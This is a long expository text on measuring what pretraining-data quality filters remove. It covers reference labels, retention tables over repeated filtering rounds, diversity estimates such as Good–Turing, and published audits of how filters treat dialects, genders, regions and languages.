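Three recent projects each used a different source of reference labels: an expert, a group of volunteers and a stronger model. Their methods also apply to checking what a quality filter discards, though none of the projects did this.

Pizzorno (2026), in *Correction as Annotation*, trained a grammatical parser for medieval Latin on 160 household inventories from Marseille. In each of nine rounds, the current model analysed about 200 new sentences, and Pizzorno corrected its analyses and trained a new model on all the corrections so far. Pizzorno chose the sentences at random within fixed quotas for short, medium and long ones, regardless of how difficult they were for the model.

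Each batch was a fair sample of the inventories, so the rounds can be compared. The share of words whose grammatical links needed correcting fell from 54% to between 14% and 18%, which reflects a real improvement. If the model had picked the sentences it was least sure of, a high correction rate might only have meant that it was good at finding hard ones, and its confident mistakes might never have been checked. A filter that sends people only its borderline documents has the same weakness, since a document in an unfamiliar dialect may score far below the threshold and never be checked.

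Pizzorno also tested each model on the same 200 sentences, which were kept out of the training batches. Over nine rounds, the share of words with the correct grammatical link and label rose from 48% to 92%, but rare vocabulary improved much less. Of 69 word forms that the first model traced to the wrong dictionary entry, the last model still got 51 wrong. Many of the remaining errors of this kind involved local or technical words, such as the name of a silk fabric.

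As the only annotator, Pizzorno couldn't measure agreement between people, but did check for consistency over time. Sixty-four sequences of words happened to occur in more than one round, and the decisions about them matched more than 99% of the time. A developer can run the same test by adding documents that a reviewer has already judged to a later batch. The test detects drift but not a stable bias, and repeated formulas are the easiest case to judge consistently. Pizzorno estimates that a second expert might have settled about a third of the final model's remaining errors differently.

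Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, used human labels to choose a classifier for training a Swiss open language model. The classifier had to separate politically or morally controversial prompts from uncontroversial ones, so that the model could be trained differently on each. They compared several models and instructions against 800 labels from volunteers at two Swiss universities. The final accuracy was 73%.

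The 73% should be judged against how often the volunteers agreed with each other. Any two of them agreed on 66% of items, and all of them agreed on only 52%. A classifier can hardly be expected to match people much more closely than they match each other. A developer who reports only the 73% hides the fact that there is no agreed set of correct labels. The figure may also be slightly too high, because the team used the labels to compare several options. The volunteers came from two universities, and they may share views about what is controversial that other people don't.

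The toxicity filter for the same model shows why a sample of the discarded documents is worth reading even after a classifier has passed its tests. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained one classifier for each of nine languages and selected the versions that did best on held-out examples, half of them toxic. They then removed the highest-scoring 5% of web documents in each language. If only 1% of the documents in a language were toxic, at least four in five of the removals would be wrong, however well the classifier had ranked them. The test set can't reveal this because its share of toxic examples doesn't reflect how common toxic text is on the web. Reading a few dozen removed documents in each language could show whether most removals were wrong.

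*No Second Run* (2026), a report on training a language model with heavy use of AI agents, describes checks with no human labels. A researcher defines what a classifier should detect, such as advertising or clinical health content. A strong model labels a set of test documents. Agents study the errors and revise the instructions. The strong model then uses the revised instructions to label training examples for a small classifier.

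The fixed test set revealed that all three classifiers shown in the report became less accurate in their second version and then improved in the third. Without it, the team might have deployed the worse version. But as *No Second Run* acknowledges, the scores measure agreement with the strong model, not with human judgement. If that model treats a dialect as a sign of low quality, a classifier that does the same will be marked correct.

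Reading a modest number of documents would show how far to trust such scores. Suppose a classifier agrees with the strong model on 95% of documents, and people who check a random sample of the strong model's yes-or-no labels agree with 85% of them. The classifier would then agree with people on between 80% and 90% of documents, allowing for sampling error. The exact figure depends on how often the classifier is right when it disagrees with the strong model. To find out, people need to read the documents where the two disagree.

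## Measuring what each round does to groups and rare material

A spot-check shows how many mistakes a filter made in one round. To find out what several rounds do to a dialect or a rare subject, a developer has to follow the same documents through all of them. A loss of a few percent is easy to overlook in one round, but these losses accumulate in a nested loop.

### A frozen reference sample

Before the first round, the developer draws a random sample of documents from each group of interest and another from the rest of the pool. People who can't see any filter scores label each document as wanted or unwanted. The developer then keeps the documents and labels fixed. The samples must also stay out of the seed set, because a filter would do better on documents it had trained on.

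In every round, the new filter scores the whole reference sample, including documents that earlier filters rejected. This takes almost no computing because the sample has at most a few thousand documents. The developer records the results in a retention table.

The table below shows an invented example of a filter meant to remove harmful text. It follows 500 documents from a small group and 500 from the rest of the pool through five rounds of nested filtering. All 1,000 are harmless, so every removal is a mistake.

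| Round | Group kept this round | Group kept so far | Rest kept this round | Rest kept so far | Group's share of harmless documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 100% | – | 100% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 470 of 500 (94%) | 94% | 495 of 500 (99%) | 99% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 432 of 470 (92%) | 86% | 490 of 495 (99%) | 98% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 389 of 432 (90%) | 78% | 485 of 490 (99%) | 97% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 342 of 389 (88%) | 68% | 480 of 485 (99%) | 96% | 3.6% |
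| 5 | 295 of 342 (86%) | 59% | 475 of 480 (99%) | 95% | 3.2% |

The last column applies to the pool, where the group supplies 5% of the harmless documents, compared with half in the sample.

The reference sample should include unwanted documents too, since a group's retention rate may be low only because the group contains more spam. *CuraWeb* tracked the shares of broad subject areas from stage to stage, without labels for wanted and unwanted documents. Its rules removed about 10% of the documents and hardly changed the mix. Its model-based filter removed games, online communities, adult pages and reference material at well above the average rate, and removed very little about religion or clothing. Few developers would want to keep the adult pages, but without labels the shares don't show how many good reference pages were lost. The finished corpus still has a larger share of reference material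 than any of the outside datasets in the comparison, so comparing finished corpora would not have revealed the loss.

### How unequal losses compound

In the table, the group's loss rises from 6% to 14% in steps of two percentage points, while the rest of the pool loses 1% each round. This assumes that the developer retrains the filter after each round on a corpus with less of the group's text, so the filter treats that text as increasingly unusual. Pope and his colleagues imagined this kind of feedback, but the figures here are only an illustration.

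A constant loss rate also reduces the group's share of the data. If the group lost 6% of its documents in every round and the rest lost 1%, 73% of the group's documents would remain after five rounds (0.94⁵), compared with 95% of the others (0.99⁵), and the group's share would fall from 5% to 3.9%. Each round would multiply the ratio of the group to the rest by 0.94/0.99, or about 0.95, so the ratio would halve in about 13 rounds.

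Both cases count as amplification, but the "this round" column can be used to distinguish them. It stays at 94% if the filter treats the group equally badly in every round, and it drops if the filter is getting worse. If it drops, a developer should suspect the retraining as well as the number of rounds.

Other kinds of loop do less damage with the same filters:

| Procedure | Group left after five rounds | Rest left | Group's share |
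|---|---|---|---|
| Nested, same filter every time | 94% | 99% | 4.8% |
| Re-scoring, last filter drops 14% of the group | 86% | 99% | 4.4% |
| Nested, new filters that each drop 6% of the group | 73% | 95% | 3.9% |
| Nested, new filters that drop 6% rising to 14% | 59% | 95% | 3.2% |

An unchanged filter removes nothing after the first round, unless it keeps a fixed percentage of documents. If it keeps the top 90%, for example, each round removes a tenth of what remains. If each round re-scores the original documents, only the last filter's scores determine what is kept, although earlier rounds can still have an indirect effect if the developer trained that filter on documents selected in those rounds.

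Detecting such differences early takes a fairly large sample. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 94% retention from 99% in a single round, a developer needs about 210 harmless documents from the group and as many from the rest. By the fifth round of the constant-loss example, retention has fallen to 73% for the group and 95% for the rest, and about 45 documents from each would be enough. But by then a nested loop has already removed more than a quarter of the group's harmless documents.

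### Average quality and the tail

A retention table covers only groups that someone has thought to include, and most kinds of document in the tail are too rare to have their own sample. A developer therefore also needs measures that apply to the corpus as a whole. The average quality score is a poor one. Suppose a pool has 900 documents on three common subjects and 100 on rare subjects, with two documents for each of 50 subjects. The filter tends to give the rare ones lower scores. On average, two rounds might go like this:

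| | Pool | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents on common subjects | 900 | 800 | 720 |
| Documents on rare subjects | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Average quality score | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Rare subjects left | 50 | 38 | 18 |
| Rare subjects found in a random sample of 500 | 38 | 25 | 13 |
| Good–Turing estimate from that sample | 5.0% | 4.2% | 2.4% |

The average score rises by construction, because the filter drops the documents with the lowest scores. Meanwhile, nearly two-thirds of the rare subjects disappear.

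*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes a widely used quality classifier that seems to favour well-written prose and miss much of the web's code. Models trained on the web text it selects do well on tests of common sense. Adding code selected for diversity partly made up for the missing code and gave the best overall results.

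### Counting kinds in equal-sized samples

The simplest measure of tail coverage is the number of different kinds in a random sample. Larger samples contain more kinds, so the samples from before and after filtering have to be the same size. Ecologists use this method, called rarefaction, to compare the number of species at different sites. *Rarefaction is currently the best approach to control for uneven sequencing effort*, a study of microbe data, repeats the draw 1,000 times to reduce the influence of chance.

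Equal-sized samples don't show how much text the filter removed. If a filter dropped a random half of the pool in the example, the remaining 500 documents would cover about 38 rare subjects. A sample of 500 from the full pool would also cover about 38, so the measure would show no change even though about 12 subjects had been lost. The developer therefore has to report the corpus size alongside the count.

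Ecologists sometimes compare samples that are equally complete instead of equally large. Shimadzu (2018), in *On species richness and rarefaction*, shows that the number of species can appear to change under one method but not the other. A developer should choose one method before the first round and use it throughout.

### The Good–Turing estimate

However large the sample, it will probably miss some kinds. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out how to estimate the missing share during their codebreaking in the Second World War. If f₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once in a sample of n documents, the probability that the next document belongs to a kind not yet seen is about

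f₁ / n

The share of singletons in a sample (documents that are the only one of their kind) estimates the chance that the next document will be of a new kind. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* (Chiu and Chao, 2016) gives Good's intuitive explanation. If the next document is the first of its kind, it will be a singleton in the enlarged sample. The order of a random sample doesn't matter, so the last document is as likely to be a singleton as any other, and that probability is the share of singletons in the sample.

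A low estimate reassures a biologist that the survey has found nearly everything common enough to matter. But when a developer compares a filtered corpus with the original pool, a falling estimate can signal a loss of rare material. In the example, it drops from 5.0% to 2.4% because the filter has removed many of the rare subjects, leaving fewer to miss. The estimate measures only how well the sample represents the filtered corpus, so it can't show whether that corpus still represents the pool.

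Many kinds can remain unseen even when the estimate is very low. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights* gives the example of a community where three species make up 50%, 30% and 15% of all individuals, and 100 others make up 0.05% each. A sample with only the three common species represents 95% of the individuals but misses 100 of the 103 species.

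Labelling errors also inflate the estimated unseen share, because a misread item often looks like the only one of its kind. Chiu and Chao examined 9,988 virus sequences from pig faeces, of which 8,025 were singletons. The formula gives an unseen share of 80%. They used the numbers of kinds seen two, three and four times to estimate that only about 2,831 of the singletons were real, which lowers the unseen share to 59%. Text has the same problem. In *Observatorio Lazaro* (2026), a database of English loanwords in the Spanish press, 46% of the words the software detected only once were errors.

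Garbled pages can also look unique, so a quality filter that removes only garbage may lower the estimate without removing any real rare material. People should therefore read the singletons, or a sample of them, before interpreting a change in the estimate.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) explains that the formula works however common or rare the kinds are. However, the formula assumes independent draws. *Forking* (2026) used the method to predict how often new text would continue a passage in a way not seen in the training text, and the prediction was too low. One likely reason is that neighbouring passages of natural text aren't independent. Drawing single documents at random from the whole corpus, rather than reading a few complete files, avoids much of this problem.

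### Minimum counts, clusters and model loss

A developer can also divide the corpus into cells, such as every combination of region and subject, and count how many contain at least 50 documents. This makes complete gaps easy to find. But a cell that shrinks from a million documents to 60 still passes, and a broad cell can pass because of one large topic even if its smaller topics disappear.

Clusters, unlike cells, don't require labels. An encoder is a model that turns each document into a vector, and it can place similar documents close together. Before the first round, the developer groups the pool's vectors into clusters, then counts how many documents remain in each cluster after every round. The encoder and the cluster boundaries must stay fixed, because otherwise a change in the counts could come from them instead of the filter.

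Many researchers reduce the vectors to a single diversity score, which is riskier. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) distinguishes three components of diversity: the number of kinds, how evenly items are spread among them, and how different the kinds are from each other. Su, Wegmann and colleagues built series of five datasets in which only one component changed, and checked whether 21 measures ranked them correctly. No measure responded to one component alone. A score can therefore stay level while a filter removes rare kinds, if the remaining items are spread more evenly among the kinds that are left.

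The most popular measure, the average distance between all pairs of items, did only about half as well on real sentences from Wikipedia as on simulated data. Graph entropy did best overall. With an encoder designed to recognise writing style, the measures could not detect differences in subject. An encoder trained on meaning creates the opposite risk for dialects, because it may put a dialect page and a standard page about the same event in the same place. If the filter then removes the dialect page, the cluster remains and the measures may not detect the loss.

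Finally, a developer can train a small model on the corpus after each round and measure its loss on rare text from outside the training data. This is the most direct test of whether a model can still learn about rare material, but it requires a training run every round. A smaller corpus can raise the loss by itself, so the developer should compare the result with that of a model trained on a random selection of the same size. An average over many rare subjects can also hide the fact that filtering has removed one of them entirely.

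A model's loss also differs from its usefulness. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* measured models' loss on the high-quality collections that had served as examples for the filter. As the filter became stricter, the loss on all but one of these collections first fell and then rose, which did not match the models' benchmark results. A very strict filter can thus move the corpus away from the examples it was meant to resemble while benchmark results show no problem.

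### Labels that don't depend on the filter

Neither the group labels nor the encoder should come from the filter that the developer is testing. In the earlier example of 1,000 documents, the filter kept 42 of 100 dialect documents. Suppose the developer identifies the dialect with the filter's own features, which recognise only the 50 documents that differ most from the standard language. The filter keeps 8 of these and 34 of the 50 milder ones, but the developer counts all the milder ones as standard language. The dialect's measured retention is therefore 16% instead of 42%.

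An encoder taken from the filter can cause the opposite mistake. If the filter can't tell dialect from garbled text, its encoder will probably put both in one cluster, and the loss of the dialect will look like successful cleaning.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) analyses this problem for bank loans, where lenders are often not allowed to ask about race and regulators have to guess it from names and addresses. In its simplest example, a bank approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and no one in a poor one. Group A makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, and group B makes up the rest. The two neighbourhoods are the same size, so the bank approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 points. A regulator who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's larger group will find approval rates of 100% for group A and 0% for group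 B, a gap of 100 points. This estimate is too high because the labelling errors and the bank's decisions both depend on neighbourhood.

Using probabilities helps in this example. If the regulator counts each person in the rich neighbourhood as 70% group A and 30% group B, the estimate is exactly 40 points. But this works only if the bank treats neighbours from different groups alike. A filter that reacts to dialect will treat two pages from the same website differently, so the method will underestimate the gap.

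Label errors unrelated to the filter usually make the gap between groups look smaller. These errors are common in rare languages, because a small share of mislabeled pages from a huge language can outnumber all the real pages in a small one. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual web corpus, reports that text from a related larger language sometimes makes up more than 90% of what the software labels as a small language. If 90% of the "dialect" pages in the example were really in the standard language, the filter's measured recall for the dialect would be 86% instead of 57%. Recall for the standard language is 89%, so the measured gap would shrink from 32 percentage points to 3.

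Clean test sets understate how often this happens. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had volunteers label lines of web text in 109 languages, then tested eight language identifiers on them. GlotLID, one of the best, had an average F1 score of 96.5% on a standard set of professionally translated sentences but 68.6% on the web text, counting only the languages it supports in each. Existing identifiers had selected most of the text for labelling, so the test probably misses pages that none of them recognise.

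Dialect labels can be even less accurate, including those assigned with high confidence. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American Language to check web pages that a common classifier had labelled as that dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the pages to which the classifier gave a probability of 50–60%, but in only 23.0% of those at 90% or above. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. A quality filter should remove such lists, but in a retention table their removal would look like bias against the dialect.

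To measure effects by identity, a developer can use what people write about themselves on their websites, as the AboutMe audit did, or compare how often particular words appear before and after filtering, as OpenAI did with image captions. In either case, people who know the group should check the labels in the reference sample, which is small enough to make this practical.

### FineWeb-CLaR: labels by region and cultural topic

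*FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) labelled a corpus of 30.9 billion web documents by region and cultural topic to compare it with 277 tests of models' cultural knowledge. The paper did not study a filter, but a developer could use the same kinds of label in a retention table.

The region labels come from web addresses alone. The team used Common Crawl records to build a table of 1.3 million domains, host names and beginnings of paths, each with the region that most of the evidence supported. Where the table had no match, they used a country code such as .de as weaker evidence. The method assigned a region to 25.6% of the documents. Because it never reads the text, it works equally well on documents that a filter has dropped, and writing quality can't affect the label directly.

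The labels are still rough. Of the highest-confidence labels, 41% matched the region declared on the page and 22% matched the server's location. A site's region and its server's location can legitimately differ, for example when an Egyptian site uses a French server. An address also doesn't show where the author lives.

To identify topics, the team divided the corpus into locales, each a pair of a language and a region, such as Arabic in Egypt. In each of the 5,954 locales with enough text, they sampled up to 10,000 documents, turned them into vectors and grouped them into topics, about 135 per locale on average. They compared each topic's vector with descriptions of 14 cultural categories, such as knowledge, dialects, and norms and morals. A language model then reviewed nearly all the matches.

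When the world was divided into 19 large regions, all 266 combinations of region and category had at least 50 documents. But 9.6% of the combinations of locale and category had fewer than 50. Chichewa in Malawi had only 546 documents in total and fewer than 50 in each of the 14 categories, which the regional figures did not show.

An earlier version of the analysis included only about a fiftieth of the English documents, which made the whole Caribbean appear to lack material. In the full corpus, the number of English documents from the Caribbean rose from 1.4 million to 66.5 million, and the gap disappeared. The region's other main languages had 3.6 million documents in both versions, so a developer who looked only at the regional total could miss a loss in those languages.

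The counts depend on unreliable topic labels. Two people matched 100 topics to the categories by hand and settled on an answer for 85. The automatic labels agreed with only 22.4% of those answers. Al Ghussin and colleagues then reassigned labels at random, at the observed error rate, 1,000 times. All 266 regional combinations stayed above 50 documents every time, so that result is robust. The figure for locales is not robust, because the share of combinations below 50 documents rose from 9.6% to 51.5% when the team assigned each topic entirely to one category instead of spreading it over all 14.

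The encoder was weakest for languages outside its documented coverage, where 67% of topics fitted all 14 categories about equally well, compared with 46% in the other languages. A developer who used these labels to look for losses of rare material would therefore have the least reliable measurements for some of the languages most at risk.

A single domain supplied more than half of the documents in 34% of locales, and every document in 83 locales. Some of these domains are machine-translated content farms, which a good filter should remove. A retention table by locale should therefore also give the number of websites left, so a developer can tell whether a sudden drop comes from one site or many.

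## What audits of filtered corpora have found

Several research groups have tested whose material filters remove from web text and images. Nearly all of these audits cover a single pass, and none of the best-known ones follows a corpus through successive rounds, so their results apply most directly to the first round of repeated filtering.

### Mentions of gender and region

In a recent audit, Stranisci and colleagues started with 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl. They picked out sentences that mention a person, a nationality or a gender identity, and used the public database Wikidata to assign each mention to a gender or region.

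They then ran four filters on the sentences. Two are word lists: a list of slurs, and the blocklist of mostly sexual words that C4's developers used. The other two are classifiers: the toxicity filter from Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, and HateBERT, which learned from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The audit also covered three guardrails, which are models that check a deployed system's prompts and answers for harmful content. The table gives the share of sentences that each system flagged:

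| | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual-word blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

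The sexual-word blocklist was the only filter that flagged transgender people and women much more often than others. The slur list flagged transgender people less often than cisgender people, which Stranisci and colleagues attribute to its lack of slurs aimed at transgender people. HateBERT flagged almost nothing.

All three guardrails showed the same pattern as the blocklist. Filtering may therefore remove text about these groups from the training data, and a guardrail may later block what the finished model writes about them.

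### How the choice of sentences affects the rates

Stranisci and colleagues report calculating these rates on sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so the rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary web text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran the same blocklist on text from the same crawl without this selection, and it flagged between 1.6% and 4.2% of mentions of named people, depending on the group.

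Selecting sentences this way can hide differences. Dolma's classifier flagged 0.9% of mentions of Western women and 0.3% of mentions of Western men in the unselected text, but it flagged mentions of women and men at almost equal rates in the selected sentences. The two audits identified mentions differently, but the selection probably explains much of the contrast.

Looking only at flagged sentences can also make a word list seem to treat groups differently when it doesn't. Suppose a slur list flags 1% of all sentences about each of two groups, and a sexual-word list flags another 2% of sentences about the first group and another 6% about the second. The slur list then accounts for one in three flagged sentences about the first group but only one in seven about the second, so it seems to flag the second group less than half as often. This effect could partly explain the slur list's lower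 rate for transgender people.

The published rates also don't quite fit the paper's description of the sample. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one of the four filters, the four rates for any group would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender people they add up to 77%, so at least 23% of those sentences passed all four filters. It is unclear how these sentences entered the sample.

In the audit, the blocklist flagged 99.3% of sentences that mention Central Americans, and Llama-Guard flagged 95.9%, compared with 26.2% for other regions. The paper doesn't report how many of these sentences there were, only that each region in the comparison had at least 50 of the 9,975 total. The slur list's rate of 0.2% would be impossible with fewer than 400 sentences, so the sample is probably large enough.

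The selection of the sample is a bigger problem, because most of the sentences in it had been flagged. The 99.3% therefore means that flagged sentences about Central Americans nearly always contained a word from the blocklist. It doesn't measure how often a filter would flag a sentence about them in the whole pool. A rate so close to 100% also suggests that many of the sentences came from a few adult websites.

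### What the annotators would have kept

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and weighed the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged and 88.5% of those the filters flagged.

The students' most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information. One such sentence, which Dolma's classifier had flagged, described how a wart is scraped for examination. The filters also missed sentences that the students wanted to remove, including an advertisement for webcam performers that passed all four.

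The two students agreed on 85% of the sentences, but two people who each kept a random 83% would agree on about 72%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Here it was 0.46, so the judgments depended a good deal on which student made them.

The sample also deliberately included extra sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so the 88.5% figure can't be applied to everything the filters flag. The students might have wanted to remove many more of the sentences that all the systems flagged.

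### African American Language

Mentions of a group show only how filters treat text about its members. To study text written by members, Deas and colleagues searched 12 open corpora for African American Language, using a dialect classifier developed on tweets. The dialect made up 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, and 0.03% in FineWeb. In FineWeb-Edu, whose developers kept only educational pages, it made up 0.0009%.

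Deas and colleagues then tested 16 filters on equal numbers of RedPajama-v2 documents in the dialect and in White Mainstream English, the variety normally used in American schools and newspapers. On average, thirteen filters gave the dialect documents lower scores and three gave them higher scores. Two of those three were trained with Wikipedia as the example of good writing.

That is surprising, since Wikipedia's style is formal. It may be because many of the documents weren't really in the dialect. Deas and colleagues chose documents to which the dialect classifier gave a probability of at least 80%, and in the checks described earlier, native speakers found that such documents are often lists of search terms or musicians' names. A filter trained on Wikipedia may favour pages about music whatever their dialect.

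The 13 to 3 result is good evidence that most filters score the dialect documents lower, but weaker evidence that the dialect is the cause, because these documents were also about a third shorter on average and many filters give short documents lower scores. Deas and colleagues also compared average scores, not the share of documents that each filter would drop at a realistic threshold.

In a second experiment, Deas and colleagues compared three sources of the dialect: transcripts of conversations, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. A developer who tests a filter only on tweets could misjudge how it treats other text in the same dialect. Transcripts are rare on the web, so they suggest that the choice of sources may affect the dialect's share more than the choice of filter.

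The best-known finding about this dialect is older. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the sexual-word blocklist. They used the same dialect classifier and assigned each document to its most likely dialect:

| Dialect | Documents removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
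| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other English | 7.2% |

Deas and colleagues later counted 447,032 documents in African American Language without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%. This broadly confirms the earlier figure, but it doesn't independently confirm the dialect labels, because both studies used the same classifier to assign them.

The blocklist drops any document that contains even one listed word, which makes long documents more likely to be removed. It removed about 8% of C4's documents but 21% of its tokens, so the removed documents averaged roughly 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the rest. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned science, medicine, law and politics.

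### How quality filters respond to topic

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most came without the code needed to repeat the filtering. As a result, auditors often have to rebuild a filter from its description.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) audited GPT-3's quality filter. They trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages linked in popular Reddit posts from random web pages. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers and compared each school's average score with information about its area.

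Schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher, even with the other factors held constant, but each effect was small. A doubling of local home values, or a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees, was associated with a score one point higher. Together, the factors explained 14% of the variation between schools.

An article's topic mattered much more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by nine points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by five.

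The filter's scores had little to do with other ideas of quality. It gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news sites, and scored prize-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction. On essays from an English language exam, the question a candidate answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's mark did.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten quality and language filters on 10.3 million websites. They used each site's "about" page to identify its subject, its location and its owner's occupation, then ran the filters on another page from the same site. The country labels were 91% accurate.

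Topic again had some of the largest effects, especially for quality filters. When Lucy and colleagues set the filter modelled on GPT-3's to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages, it removed 33% of pages from home inspectors' sites and 24% from realtors' sites. When they set it to keep only the top-scoring 10%, it kept 38% of pages from news correspondents' sites. Pages from people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on average.

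Lucy and colleagues found that the filters generally removed a larger share of organisations' pages than of individuals'. One set of rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. The team had expected organisations to do better because they can afford professional writers.

Removal rates varied most by region for the filters meant to keep only English. One of them removed pages associated with Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages were in English but were misclassified because they contained many foreign names, and others mixed English with another language. The audit may understate the problem, because Lucy and colleagues had to start from pages that another language identifier had already scored as more likely than not to be English.

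These two audits suggest that a developer who finds a low retention rate for a region or dialect should compare pages on the same topic before attributing the low rate to the way people write. But if a community writes mostly about topics that the filter scores low, the filter still removes its text.

### Captioned images

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited the use of OpenAI's CLIP to filter DataComp's small pool of 12.8 million captioned images. The filter keeps the 30% of pairs whose image and caption match best according to CLIP.

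Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face-analysis software on 100,000 images and studied about 11,000 that had a single face. The software labelled 42.1% more of these faces male than female before filtering and 63.9% more after, so the female share fell from about 41% to 38%. Among children and teenagers, girls passed the filter more often than boys, but among older people men passed more often than women.

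The researchers call this "exclusion amplification" because the filter removes more from a group that is already underrepresented. The term describes a change in a single pass. They didn't test whether a second round would widen the gap again.

The results for race don't follow this pattern. White faces were the most common but passed less often than Black or Latino faces, and Asian faces passed least often. The race labels are less reliable, because Hong and colleagues assigned them by comparing each face's CLIP vector with those of people whose race was known. The filter's scores come from the same kind of model, so the labels and scores may share its errors.

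Language made a larger difference. English captions passed 48% of the time, compared with 30% of all captions, so English would have risen from 35.5% of the pool to about 57% of what remained. Among the other languages, Western ones such as Spanish and Dutch passed most often. Captions that mention LGBTQ+ identities also passed less often than those that mention other identities.

The Self-Filtering loop used the same pool, so applying Hong and colleagues' labels to the data selected in each round would show whether any of these gaps grow.

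### Where filters disagree

Different filters can change a group's share in opposite directions. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each removed. They divided people by gender and into Western and postcolonial groups, the latter including minorities in Western countries such as African Americans. The table shows five of the filters:

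| Filter | Western men | Postcolonial men | Western women | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual-word blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Slur list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Dolma classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word lists and the toxicity classifier removed more mentions of women, while both quality filters removed more mentions of men. The quality filters also removed far more text, so they had a larger effect on the gender balance. Women account for 21.5% of the mentions in the samples. The blocklist alone would lower this to about 21.2%, and the OpenWebText filter alone would raise it to about 24.7%.

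A developer who used both might therefore end up with a larger share of mentions of women than before, but still lose particular kinds of text about women, such as pages on sexual health. A retention table needs to cover topics as well as groups to show such losses.

The quality filters were also poor at removing toxic text. The filter based on OpenWebText kept about 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged. The one based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of the flagged ones. Both filters therefore slightly raised the share of flagged sentences in the corpus.

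AboutMe reports similar disagreements between filters. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the 10% of pages that a Wikipedia-based classifier scored highest, 35% of the pages from laureates' sites survived. A language identifier removed 13% of the laureates' pages but only about 5% of all pages.

### Mistakes by the filter and effects of the criterion

A group can have a low retention rate because the filter makes mistakes or because of the developer's criterion. Retraining the classifier can reduce the mistakes, but if the criterion is the cause, the developer has to decide whether to change it.

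The sexual-word blocklist seems to cause both kinds of loss. Dodge and colleagues found that it was especially likely to remove documents that mention sexual orientation. In a sample of 50 removed documents containing the words "lesbian" and "gay", they judged 22% and 36%, respectively, to be neither sexual nor offensive. These false removals included discussions of same-sex marriage. The rest fitted the list's purpose, so a perfect filter with the same criterion would also have removed many documents with these words.

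Stranisci and Hardmeier's results for women also partly reflect the filtering criterion. Among the Western women mentioned in the text that the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the most common in the full sample. A developer who wants to exclude pornography would expect this, but a list that matches single words can't distinguish pornography from a news report about someone who works in it.

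CLIP is clearly at fault for the language bias. The filter is supposed to keep captions that describe their images, and an accurate Thai caption does that as well as an English one. OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions, so its scores are less reliable for other languages. Differences in how captions are written across websites may also contribute, but Hong and colleagues could not measure this for the whole pool.

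It is often impossible to tell whether a quality filter removed a document by mistake or because of how it defines quality. If "high quality" means only "similar to Wikipedia, books and popular links", a low score for a poem is correct, because the poem is unlike most of those examples. Nobody can count false removals until the developer writes down what the filter should keep. Gururangan and colleagues argue that no single standard of quality suits every purpose, and recommend that developers document and justify the one they choose.

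### What filtering gains

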